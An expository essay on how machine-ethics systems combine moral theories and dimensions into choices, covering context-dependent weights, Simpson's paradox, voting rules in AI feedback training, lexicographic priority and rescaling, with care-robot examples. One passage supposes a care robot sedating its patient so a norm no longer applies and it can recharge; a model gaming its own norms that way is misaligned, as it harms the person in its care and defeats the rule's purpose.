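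The utilitarian score for the left room depends on a forecast of the blockade, which the robot doesn't have time to do properly, so that score gets a factor of 0.1. The other three factors are 1. For the left room, the product method gives weights of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. The minimum method gives 0.1 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. The weights for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

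In Szabo and Modgil's example, utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology scores them 0 and 3. With the minimum method, the totals are 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. The example shows how the adjustment works, but the robot would have made the same choice without it, because the initial credences give totals of 0.6 and 1.2.

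The two methods differ more when several factors are low. No factor is above 1, so in the product method low factors compound and high ones can't make up for them, although Szabo and Modgil call the product risk-neutral on the ground that they can. If limited resources and uncertainty each give utilitarianism a factor of 0.5, the product method lowers its weight from 0.6 to about 0.27, while the minimum method lowers it only to about 0.56. The two factors will often reflect the same poor forecast, which the product method then counts twice. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to use either method.

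### Every theory favours the left room, and the robot goes right

A second version of the example replaces deontology with two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows moral rules where they apply and calculates consequences where they don't. The robot has a rule about saving lives, which applies to the patient in the right room, but no rule about insulin. The left room scores higher under both theories.

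The robot's computer is now so limited that every score based on calculation gets a factor of 0.1. Only the score that two-level utilitarianism gives the right room is based on a rule, so its factor is 1. With the product method, the weights and scores are as follows.

| Theory | Weight for left room | Score of left room | Weight for right room | Score of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
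| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although it scores lower on both theories. If both rooms had the same weights, whatever they were, the left room would have won by exactly one point, because it scores one point more on each theory. The right room gains because the adjustment almost removes its score of 0 and leaves its score of 3. The left room's two scores are equally unreliable, so the rescaling restores the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the doubt about its score of 4 has no effect on its total.

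Szabo and Modgil prove that such reversals are possible for any method that meets two requirements. First, if some theory scores one action higher than another theory scores a second action, there must be weights that put the first action ahead overall. Second, the context must be able to produce any weights for any action. Such a method violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an action ranks higher overall if every theory scores it higher.

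For the proof, suppose every theory scores the left room above the right, but theory *v* scores the right room higher than theory *u* scores the left. If we put almost all of the left room's weight on *u* and almost all of the right room's weight on *v*, we can bring the left room's total as close as we like to *u*'s score for it (1 in the table), and the right room's total to *v*'s score for it (3). The right room then has the higher total.

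The context can produce such weights with either the product or the minimum method. With the product method, each factor can be proportional to the desired weight divided by the theory's initial credence. With the minimum method, each factor can be the desired weight multiplied by the smallest initial credence. The factor is then smaller than the theory's own credence, so it alone determines the result.

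The theorem shows that some context reverses the order, but not that such contexts are common. If everything else in the table stays the same, the robot goes right only when the factor for act utilitarianism in the right room is below about 0.24. With the factors that Szabo and Modgil chose, the minimum method doesn't reverse the order. It gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the left room and 0.2 and 0.8 for the right, so the totals are 2.5 for the left and 2.4 for the right.

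### The comparison with Simpson's paradox

Szabo and Modgil do not think the reversal must be a defect. They regard it as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into groups makes a statistical association appear, disappear or reverse. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), early data showed that the fatality rate among people with Covid-19 was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

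Szabo and Modgil use the better-known case of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants overall, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* lists six departments separately.

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women who applied | Men who applied |
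|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of these six departments, not in all of them as Szabo and Modgil write. The overall gap still comes mainly from where people applied. About 51% of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did.

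An overall admission rate is a weighted sum of the departments' admission rates, where the weights are the shares of a group's applicants who applied to each department. The departments correspond to the moral theories, their admission rates to the scores, and men and women to the two rooms. Men and women have different weights, as the two rooms do. The University of Pennsylvania page recalculates both overall rates with the same weights, based on all applicants to each department, and gets 39% for men and 43% for women.

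The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in statistics, no weights can reverse the order if the lowest rate on one side is above the highest rate on the other. Likewise, the robot will always choose a dominant action whose worst score is higher than the other action's best. If the left room had scored 4 and 5 against 0 and 3, the robot would have gone left with any positive weights.

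The comparison explains the reversal but gives little reason to accept the robot's choice. The overall rates are a poor guide to whether Berkeley's departments treated women unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a drug that improves recovery among both men and women but seems useless overall, because women recover less often and were more likely to receive it. The encyclopedia recommends approving the drug. If the robot's case is similar, the robot should go to the left room.

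Sometimes the weights should depend on the action. The encyclopedia describes Richard Jeffrey's example of a businessman who would profit from buying a property whoever wins an election, but buying it makes a candidate he dislikes more likely to win. Suppose the property is worth 1 to him, her victory is worth −10, and buying raises her chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Buying then has an expected value of 1 − 6 = −5, and not buying has −4. He should not buy, even though buying is better whether she wins or loses.

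In Jeffrey's example, the businessman's own action changes the probabilities that serve as weights. The robot's choice of room can't change how plausible utilitarianism is. The rooms differ only in how well the robot has worked out the utilitarian score, so the example doesn't justify the reversal either.

A better defence of Szabo and Modgil would be that the two theories agree for a bad reason. Both score the left room higher because both rely on the robot's hasty forecast about the blockade, so their agreement is weak evidence that the left room is better. That is a reason to doubt the scores, but it doesn't show that lowering the weights is a good way to deal with the doubt.

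### Moving the zero point

A simple calculation, which Szabo and Modgil do not make, shows how fragile the result is. Subtract 3 from both of the scores that come from two-level utilitarianism, and leave everything else in the table unchanged. The left room now scores 1 on both theories and the right room 0 on both. The totals are

Left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0

Right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 0 = 0

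The robot goes left, although two-level utilitarianism still scores the left room one point higher than the right. With shared weights, the subtraction would have lowered both totals by the same amount without changing their order. With the weights in the table, the subtraction lowers the left room's total by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the right room's by 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. Subtracting just 0.9 instead of 3 would also reverse the order.

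How serious this objection is depends on whether the zero point means anything. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, point out that the standard use of the credence-weighted sum assumes that it does. On this assumption, we can tell whether a theory judges an action good, neutral or bad, and can compare these levels between theories. Subtracting 3 then produces a different theory, on which saving the patient is neutral instead of good, so we should expect the choice to change.

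The reply succeeds only if something sets the zero point for each theory, and the example doesn't make clear what does. A natural choice is to score letting both rooms burn as 0. Saving the patient is surely better than that on any utilitarian view, so act utilitarianism should then score the right room above 0. If we add 1 to both of its scores, the totals become 2.8 for the left room and about 2.74 for the right, so the robot goes left.

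Scores can also measure losses. The 2023 paper has a similar dilemma, in which the robot can go either to a room where people may be trapped or to one where a person has collapsed. The utilitarian scores are −1 and −2, because neither option does good overall. Scoring what the robot saves and scoring what it fails to save are both reasonable, and they lead to the same choice if the actions share weights. But a robot whose weights differ between actions might save the patient under one scoring method and the insulin under the other.

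### When dimensions replace theories

The arithmetic is the same if the scores belong to moral dimensions. The problem could easily arise when one dimension is past experience, because a robot has tried some actions more often than others. In the following invented example, a care robot can call the night nurse, whom it has called many times, or a neighbour, whom it has called once. Effects on others and experience each start with a weight of 0.5. Because a single call gives little evidence, the designer multiplies the weight of experience by 0.1 for the neighbour and then rescales the weights.

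| Action | Others | Experience | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the nurse | 6 | 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Call the neighbour | 5 | 1 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 4.64 |

The robot calls the neighbour, although she is the worse choice on both dimensions. It has less information about her, so it gives her low score for experience almost no weight. If that score had been higher than her other score, the same adjustment would have counted against her. The designer meant the adjustment only to express caution, but it favours unfamiliar actions whenever their records look poor.

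The reasons for adjusting the weights of moral theories apply less well to dimensions. Moral theories are rival ways of judging a whole action, so if one can't be applied properly in some situation, a designer might reasonably turn to the others. Dimensions are parts of a single judgment, and each still matters when it is hard to assess. A patient's welfare matters just as much when the robot predicts it badly, so poor predictions are no reason to give her welfare less weight and her privacy more.

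Weights can still depend on context, as long as the same weights apply to every action. Szabo and Modgil imagine a traveller, Sally, choosing between Malaga and Lanzarote with the help of an AI assistant. She favours Malaga after asking about carbon emissions, and the assistant reminds her that she has usually cared about good-value hotels. She answers that sustainability matters more on this trip because she will hardly be in the hotel. Her new priorities apply to both destinations, so a destination that is worse on both sustainability and hotel value still can't come out ahead.

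### Correcting the score instead

If a score is unreliable, the designer can usually improve the estimate and leave the weights alone. Utilitarians do this when they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) explains that improbable outcomes then count for less within the score, although the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that reducing outcomes to single numbers often gives counterintuitive results. In the dilemma from Szabo and colleagues, four people are registered as living behind the closed door, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are at home. The expected number of lives in the utilitarian calculation is therefore two, and the designer doesn't need to lower the credence of utilitarianism to account for the uncertainty about whether they are home.

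The same method works for the insulin. Suppose the insulin would save 20 people if the blockade lasted and nobody if it ended soon. A robot that is sure the blockade will last expects to save 20 people by going left. If its forecast has only a 50% chance of being right, the robot should expect to save 10, which is far more than the one patient in the right room. The patient would come first on this count only if the chance were below 5%. An unreliable forecast therefore doesn't settle which way the robot should go, because a chance of saving many people can be worth more than the certainty of saving one.

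Sometimes a robot knows that its predictions are poor but has no probabilities for the alternatives. It can then move each prediction towards a typical value for similar cases, as the care robot did when it combined its predictions with past averages:

Corrected score = r × prediction + (1 − r) × typical value

Here *r* is the reliability of the prediction, between 0 and 1. Let *r* be 0.1 for every score based on calculation in the table with the two utilitarian theories. Suppose the typical values are 0.5 for act utilitarianism and 1.5 for two-level utilitarianism. The score of 3 is based on a rule, so it doesn't change.

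| Theory (weight for both rooms) | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism (0.6) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Two-level utilitarianism (0.4) | 1.75 | 3 |
| Total | 1.03 | 1.47 |

The robot goes to the right room, as Szabo and Modgil's robot did, but the left room no longer scores higher on both theories. Moving the zero point no longer affects the choice, because if we subtract 3 from all the values for two-level utilitarianism, including the typical one, both totals fall by 1.2. Multiplying the predictions by 0.1 without adding a typical value would bring the problem back, because it would pull every score towards zero, wherever the designer had put the zero point.

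The typical value needs supporting evidence. If it were 3 instead of 1.5 for two-level utilitarianism, the left room's total would be 1.57 and the robot would go left. A designer can look for such evidence in records of earlier fires, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence that a theory's weight should be 0.13 for one room and 0.6 for the other.

The correction for novelty is simpler. The ban on vehicles in the park is a rule that needs an exception, not an imprecise estimate of how bad it is to let the ambulance in. The designer should therefore change the ambulance's score under that rule and keep the weight of norms as it was.

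These corrections require access to the reasoning behind a score. Szabo and Modgil start from scores and credences that people gave in surveys, and they acknowledge that these numbers omit how and why a theory reaches its evaluations. With only those numbers, a designer may be able to adjust only the weights. It would then be safer to find each theory's lowest factor across the available actions and apply it to all of them. In the robot's case, this gives both theories a factor of 0.1, so the weights return to 0.6 and 0.4 and the left room scores higher, 2.2 to 1.2. But the well-founded score for saving the patient then loses as much influence as the guesses about insulin.

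## Rules for turning several scores into one choice

A designer who has settled the scores and gives every action the same weights must still decide how to turn the scores into a choice. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. During evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant factors and judges each option on them. During assessment, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible ones. During decision, it selects a permissible option and carries it out, and here it may also consider efficiency or a user's morally unimportant preferences. The care robot skipped assessment, because it took the action with the highest total whether or not that action was permissible.

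In one example, a program must decide whether to remove a post containing the wartime photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Each option is marked as favourable, unfavourable or neutral on three factors.

| Factor | Remove the post | Leave it up |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a naked child | + | − |
| Is in the public domain | neutral | + |
| Is a historical document | − | + |

If the program counts favourable marks, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If it uses only the most decisive factor for each option, and that factor is history for removal and the child for leaving the post up, the options tie because each gets a minus. If it requires two favourable marks, it permits only leaving the post up. If it rejects any option with an unfavourable mark, it permits neither.

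Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish three kinds of aggregation that people tend to treat as one. Value aggregation combines different considerations into one evaluation of an option, as the care robot's total does. Uncertainty aggregation averages an option's value over the situations the machine might be in and the moral outlooks that might be right, weighted by probability. Choice aggregation turns several people's rankings into a collective choice. Their formula for uncertainty uses the same probabilities for every option, so it can't produce a reversal like the one in the burning hospital.

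For value aggregation, they set conditions that they regard as minimal. For example, adding a neutral consideration must leave the result unchanged, and adding a good one must raise it. Averaging fails this test, because including a good score of 2 alongside a score of 4 lowers the average from 4 to 3. Judging an option by its worst score also fails, because another good score can't raise the minimum. The decisive-factor rule from their own example fails too, because a favourable factor that isn't decisive changes nothing. A designer who accepts the conditions is left with a rule close to adding the scores.

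### Asking people instead

When designers can't agree on how to combine considerations, they could ask many people what the machine should do and combine the answers. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only shifts the moral problem to deciding whom to ask, how to measure and weigh the answers, and which procedure to use. They think this can make matters worse, because it may hide these decisions inside a trained model.

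The choice of procedure alone can determine the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant run-off voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the head-to-head contests, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

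Conitzer and colleagues defend social choice theory, the mathematical study of such procedures, as a guide for training AI systems. Baum and Slavkovik present their own argument as a reply. But Conitzer and colleagues concede that deciding who the stakeholders are and how much each person's input counts requires care, and they see the theory as a source of tools for making those decisions well.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger reply, that developers who train chatbots on human feedback already combine people's conflicting judgments. The developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. If there were unlimited comparisons and the model could give any answer any score, it would rank the answers to a request exactly by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly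 chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate, and critics of Borda's rule complain that it rewards blandness. Few developers would describe their training as an election under that rule, but once the rule is identified, people can compare its properties with those of other rules.

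This answers the worry about hidden decisions better than the worry that the problem has only been moved. A theorem can establish that a rule favours compromise, but not that morality requires compromise. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) proposes that people also express preferences about how to make the decision, but someone must then choose how to combine those preferences. The two sides are fairly close, since Baum and Slavkovik accept that designers should keep consulting people and want the assumptions stated and open to challenge.

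Some questions may not be suitable for a vote. Suppose 60% of the public thinks that the care robot should call an ambulance against its patient's wishes. The patient could object that the decision concerns her own body and bedroom. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, under which certain decisions belong to particular individuals. Sen proved that no procedure can always satisfy this condition together with some other attractive ones, but it still matters in a case like hers. If the decision is hers, the robot should rule out calling the ambulance before it weighs any scores.

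### Five rules for the care robot

The table below applies five rules to the robot's original scores. Each cell gives the number that the rule looks at.

| Rule | Call an ambulance | Stay and watch | Obey and go to recharge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | Stay |
| Lexicographic, others first | 6 | 3 | −5 | Call |
| Lexicographic, norms first | −5 | 2 | 4 | Obey |
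| Exclude negative norm scores, then maximise the score for others | excluded | 3 | −5 | Stay |
| Maximin (best worst score) | −5 | −4 | −5 | Stay |

The weighted sum assumes a constant exchange rate between dimensions, here 1⅓ points on norms for each point for others. It also assumes that a score on one dimension doesn't change the value of a score on another. An informal forum post, *Why you can add moral value*, gives fries and ketchup as an example where this second assumption fails. We can't value them separately and add the results, because ketchup is worth more to someone who has fries. There is also a larger dispute about whether moral reasons add up at all.

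Some reasonable compromises can't get the highest weighted sum under any weights. Suppose one action scores 10 for others and 0 on norms, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to one, the better of the two extreme actions always gets at least 5, while the compromise always gets 4.

Maximin would choose staying. Political philosophers use maximin to protect whoever is worst off, which is appealing when the scores describe different people but much less so when they describe dimensions, because a dimension can't suffer. In the table, the worst score for staying is the robot's missed charge. If that scored −6 instead of −4, the weighted sum would still pick staying, with a total of 1.6, but maximin would reject it and rank calling an ambulance equal to leaving the patient on the floor. Maximin ignores the weights, so it treats a −5 for the robot as just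 as bad as a −5 for the patient.

The exclusion rule first removes any option below a minimum norm score, then compares the rest. It suits the view that a competent adult's refusal settles the matter, but the result depends on the minimum the designer sets. If the rule excluded only norm scores below −5, calling would remain and win. With a minimum of 3, only obeying would remain. Each of the three actions therefore wins for some minimum, and a minimum above 4 excludes them all. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calls the threshold for fulfilling a duty an "ethical hyper-parameter". Engineers set hyper-parameters before training, often by testing which value performs best, which would be a bad way to choose this threshold.

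An exclusion also applies however much is at stake. If the patient were bleeding heavily, the rule would still exclude the ambulance unless her condition changed the norm score. On the other hand, a list of only forbidden acts can't contradict itself as long as the machine is allowed to do nothing, though it could if it also included duties to help.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, combines exclusion with weighing. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh in an overall judgment, but it also lists a few things Claude should never do. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that firm rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but can misfire in situations nobody anticipated, so it reserves them for some behaviours with especially high stakes. This division is sensible if the forbidden acts are easy to recognise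 and almost never justified, but overriding a patient's refusal meets neither condition.

When a system that serves many people rules out certain actions, there is also the question of who decides what to exclude. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a system rules out, who decided this, and whether the restriction affects some groups more than others.

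### Strict priority and small risks

A lexicographic rule ranks the dimensions by importance and needs no rate of exchange between them. The most important dimension then decides almost every choice, because exact ties are rare when scores can take any value. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that a lexicographic objective assumes even the smallest gain on the first priority is better than a large gain on the second. Under an others-first rule, the care robot would call if calling scored 6 for others and staying scored 5.99, although its predictions are nowhere near that accurate.

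Treating small differences as ties is an obvious fix, but it can make the robot's preferences circular, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen if, for example, any difference of up to one point in the score for others counts as a tie, and norms then decide.

| Action | Others | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 2.2 | 1 |
| C | 1.4 | 2 |

A and B tie on the score for others, so the robot prefers B to A. B and C also tie on that score, so it prefers C to B. But A beats C by 1.6 points on the same score, so the robot prefers A to C, which means that whichever action it picks, it prefers another.

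*Developing a calculable conscience for AI*, a forum post, limits strict priority to the gravest wrongs. It proposes a conscience calculator, which gives each option a "conscience weight" for the wrongs it involves and chooses the option with the lowest total. The upper of two levels of wrongs contains violations of the right to life and severe violations of bodily integrity, such as torture, and the lower contains theft and minor pain. Wrongs on the same level can outweigh one another, but no number of lower wrongs outweighs an upper one. Stealing from millions of people would therefore be better than one murder, as long as the thefts didn't lead to deaths or other grave harm.

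Within the upper level, the calculator uses ordinary numbers. Letting a typical person die has a weight of 1, and violating someone's right to life has a weight of

1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

Here *h* is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and *c* is how far this is the person's own fault. For a blameless bystander who would be hard to endanger, *h* is 0.001 and the weight is about 91,000, so the machine could kill that bystander to save 100,000 people. For an extremely negligent driver, the weight is at most about 3, so the machine would injure the driver to spare four pedestrians from injury, but not to spare one. With the two levels, murder cannot be weighed against theft, but it can still be weighed against other deaths.

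Risk is harder to fit into the scheme, because almost everything we do carries some chance of killing someone. The ambulance, for example, might hit a cyclist. If every such chance belonged to the upper level, the lower level would never affect the choice. The post proposes a threshold for cases where a villain deliberately puts people in danger. As a last resort, the machine may kill the villain if the danger exceeds about 0.001 expected deaths, which is equivalent to a 0.1% risk of one person dying or a one-in-a-billion risk of a million people dying together. As the danger falls below the threshold, the villain gradually regains the right to life.

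The author chose 0.1% because it felt right. At a risk of 0.2%, the machine would accept one certain death to prevent 0.002 expected deaths. Desert or deterrence might justify that, but it is hard to defend as saving lives. The threshold also doesn't cover the ambulance, whose driver is not a villain. A designer could move all small risks to the lower level, but a robot that took a thousand such risks might well kill someone without the upper level ever applying.

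An agent that gives norms strict priority can also go wrong by making a norm no longer apply. If the care robot must not leave its patient while she is awake, it could sedate her and go to recharge without breaking the norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a norm-following agent with a lexicographic ordering that separately tracks non-compliance with norms that the agent itself is responsible for defeating.

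### Infinite weight in a detective game

Programs often imitate strict priority with a weighted sum in which one weight is enormous, as Rosen and colleagues did with their chains of norms. Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried this in *Suspect*, a text-based detective game. A language model, GPT-2, suggested possible actions, and a learning agent chose among them. Lubbers and his fellow students had scored the game's morally significant events from −3 to 3 on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The agent's reward was

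Reward = α × progress + β × morality

Lubbers represented an infinite weight as 100,000. Any moral difference between two actions would then outweigh any possible progress in the game, so progress would decide the choice only when the actions tied on morality. He compared agents with the following priorities.

| Agent | Progress in the game |
|---|---|
| Progress only | 7% completed |
| Progress, and morality with a weight of 10 | At most 3% |
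| Moral actions first, then progress | Some |
| Immoral actions first, then progress | None |
| Moral actions only | None |
| Immoral actions only | None |

Lubbers suggests that the agents got stuck because the game is so open-ended. In almost any situation an agent can do something immoral, such as hitting itself, so an agent that puts immoral actions first always has one to take and never makes progress in the game. The agent that put moral actions first did make progress, presumably because it more often had no moral action available. In the discussion, Lubbers nevertheless lists it among the agents that are almost certain to get stuck.

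The experiment is weak evidence of how much progress an agent loses by acting morally. It covered one game, with two runs of up to 10,000 steps for each extreme agent, and the 7% came from an agent in earlier research. Even 7% is low, and agents in that research completed less than 4% of each game on average. The printed formula for the action values subtracts the moral scores, although high scores are good, and doesn't show how the five scores are combined into one number. The program must have dealt with both problems in a way the formula doesn't show.

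Under strict priority, the second priority has an effect only if the first is sometimes satisfied. A care robot that always puts others first could keep straightening a patient's blanket and bringing her water until its battery ran flat, because there is nearly always some small good left to do. Strict priority works better for prohibitions, because a robot can satisfy them completely and then turn to something else.

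### An option nobody would choose

Scores often start out in different units, such as minutes of pain and percentages of battery charge. A common way to make them comparable is to rescale each dimension so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1:

Rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The care robot's scores for effects on others run from −5 to 6, a range of 11. Staying scores 3, which becomes (3 + 5) / 11 = 0.73. With the usual weights, the totals are 0.44 for calling, 0.72 for staying and 0.56 for obeying, so the robot stays.

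Suppose the robot's software finds a fourth option, such as dragging the patient down the stairs to a neighbour. This option scores −30 for others and 0 on everything else. With the original scores, its total is −12, and no one would consider it.

| Action | Rescaled total with three options | Rescaled total with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Stay and watch | 0.72 | 0.80 |
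| Obey and go to recharge | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Drag her downstairs | – | 0.34 |

The robot now leaves her on the floor. The scores for staying and obeying haven't changed, but the stairs option has widened the range for others from 11 to 36. Staying is 8 points better than obeying for the patient, which added 0.4 × 8/11 = 0.29 to its lead before but adds only 0.4 × 8/36 = 0.09 now. Obeying is still ahead by 0.13 on the other three dimensions together, so it now wins. Any fourth option that scores below about −19 for others has this effect, provided that it doesn't change the ranges of the other dimensions.

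Voting has a similar problem, because splitting one option into two can change which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the two floors of the Chinese restaurant are counted as separate options, its supporters split into two groups of 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that moral principles could act as the voters, each with its own ranking of the options.

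If a weighted Borda count combines the care robot's rankings on the four dimensions, staying gets 1.1 points, obeying 1.0 and calling 0.9. If we then add a near-copy of obeying, in which the robot uses a charger slightly farther away and does slightly worse on every dimension, obeying rises to 2.0 points and staying only to 1.7, because obeying beats the copy on every dimension. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a practical danger for chatbots, since a model can easily produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

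Both reversals violate a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the order of two options depends only on how those two compare. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule that uses only rankings, satisfies this condition and respects unanimous preferences must be a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets their way. Here the voters are moral dimensions, so a dictatorship means that one dimension always decides, as in a lexicographic rule. The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum of the original scores, because the sum uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Such a sum satisfies the condition, but it can fail to do so if the scores are rescaled across the available options.

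### Fixing the scales in advance

The remedy is to set the ends of each scale before listing the robot's options. If 0 stands for a score of −10 and 1 for a score of 10 on every dimension, the totals are 0.51 for calling, 0.59 for staying and 0.485 for obeying, which is the same ranking as in the original totals. Adding a fourth option can't change these totals, because its scores don't affect the ends of the scale.

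Fixing the ends of the scale creates a different difficulty, since −30 isn't on it. If the program records −30 as −10, an action that kills one person and an action that kills three may get the same score. It is safer to fix the size of a point instead. A designer could, for example, define one point for others as a day of moderate pain and set no lower limit on the scores. If the designer also defines a point on norms, the weights have a definite meaning too, because a doctor or a relative can say whether a day of moderate pain matters as much as 1⅓ points of broken confidence.

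The scales must also be comparable. In the Delft game, all five dimensions run from −3 to 3. Lubbers gives killing someone −3 for care and 0 on the rest. An ending in which the player fails to convince the jury and is demoted and humiliated gets −1 for care, −1 for fairness and −2 for authority. If the program added the five scores, losing the case would total −4 and count as worse than killing someone, which totals −3. Each score looks reasonable on its own scale, but −2 for authority and −2 for care are not equally bad.

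### Handing close decisions to a person

A robot could ask a person to choose when two options are nearly equal. Baum and Slavkovik mention human input as a fallback for a different case, when no option is permissible, along with choosing the least objectionable option or putting off the action. If the robot asked whenever the two best totals were within 0.05 of each other, it would have asked once the stairs were considered, when obeying led by 0.04. But this rule doesn't correct for a bad scale. If the terrible option had scored −60 instead of −30, obeying would have led by 0.08, and the robot would have left the room without asking.

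The gap between two totals is also a poor measure of how much is at stake. Calling and obeying differ by only 0.5 in the original weighted sum, but by 11 points in their effect on the patient. A better test is whether reasonable changes to the weights would change the choice. If weight moves between "others" and "norms" while the other two weights are fixed, staying remains the best action as long as the weight for "others" is between 0.19 and 0.56. A designer who is confident that the right weight lies in that range can let the robot act, but one who thinks 0.6 might be right should have it ask.

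Asking for guidance is also an action and needs its own scores. The patient asked the robot not to call anyone. If it asks the night nurse whether to respect that wish, it reveals the fall. It could ask the patient again, but she has already answered, and repeating the question until she gives in would hardly respect her refusal. The robot must also do something while it waits for a reply. If it waits beside her, it is already staying with her, and it will stay all night if nobody answers until morning.

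## Objections to adding up moral considerations

Using a weighted sum requires assuming that each moral dimension contributes separately to the total, that for any two actions either one is better or they are exactly equal, and that a point of harm can be compared with a point of norm-breaking. Philosophers and economists have challenged all three assumptions. Their objections would apply even if a designer had set every scale in advance.

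### Killing and letting die

The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and doesn't pull him out. Rachels thought Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If most killings are worse, he argued, something else about them must explain why.

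Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to the way Rachels gets from this pair of cases to a general conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, the argument assumes that a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. Kagan traces this to the "Additive Assumption", on which an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of the individual factors. In a weighted sum with fixed weights, if acts *a* and *b* differ only in that *a* is a killing, all the other terms cancel:

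V(a) − V(b) = w × (s(a) − s(b))

The difference must then be the same in every such pair, so if it is zero in the bath, it is zero everywhere.

Kagan points out that someone could use another pair of cases to argue for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a driver is rushing five badly injured people to hospital. In one version, she passes a man bleeding by the roadside, who dies because she doesn't stop. In the other, a man is trapped on the road, and she kills him by driving over him. Many people think the killing is much worse here. If one pair of cases were enough, the bath and road cases would prove contradictory conclusions about whether killing is worse in itself than letting die.

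A defender of fixed weights could reply that Smith's act is worse than Jones's, but that we fail to notice because both are so appalling. That is possible, but fixed weights would require the difference in the bath case to be as large as the obvious difference in the road case, and it is harder to believe that we would miss a difference that large.

### Adding an interaction term

A designer can accept Kagan's point and change the formula. Let *d* be the number of deaths. Let *k* be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, and let *m* be 1 if the person acts from malice and 0 otherwise. With invented numbers, the formula could be

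V = −10d − 15m − 12k + 12km

The last part is an interaction term, which affects the total only when killing and malice occur together.

| Motive | Killing one person | Letting one person die | Letting two people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malice | −22 | −10 | −20 |
| Malice | −25 | −25 | −35 |

Smith and Jones now get the same total, while the driver's act is 12 points worse if she kills. A weight that depends on context gives the same result if killing has a weight of 12 without malice and 0 with it.

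But malice is a feature of the act, so killing could have different weights in two available actions, and unequal weights can rank a worse action above a better one. The designer therefore has to check that no bad feature ever raises the total. In this formula, malice lowers the total by 15 points when someone lets a person die and by 3 points when someone kills. If the coefficient on the interaction term *km* were 20, malice would raise the score of a killing by 5 points.

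The claim that killing has a weight of 12 is now true only of acts without malice. It may seem natural to call 12 the basic weight and treat malice as an exception, but the designer could equally have used a number *g* that is 1 when malice is absent and 0 when it is present. The same formula then becomes

V = −10d − 15 + 15g − 12kg

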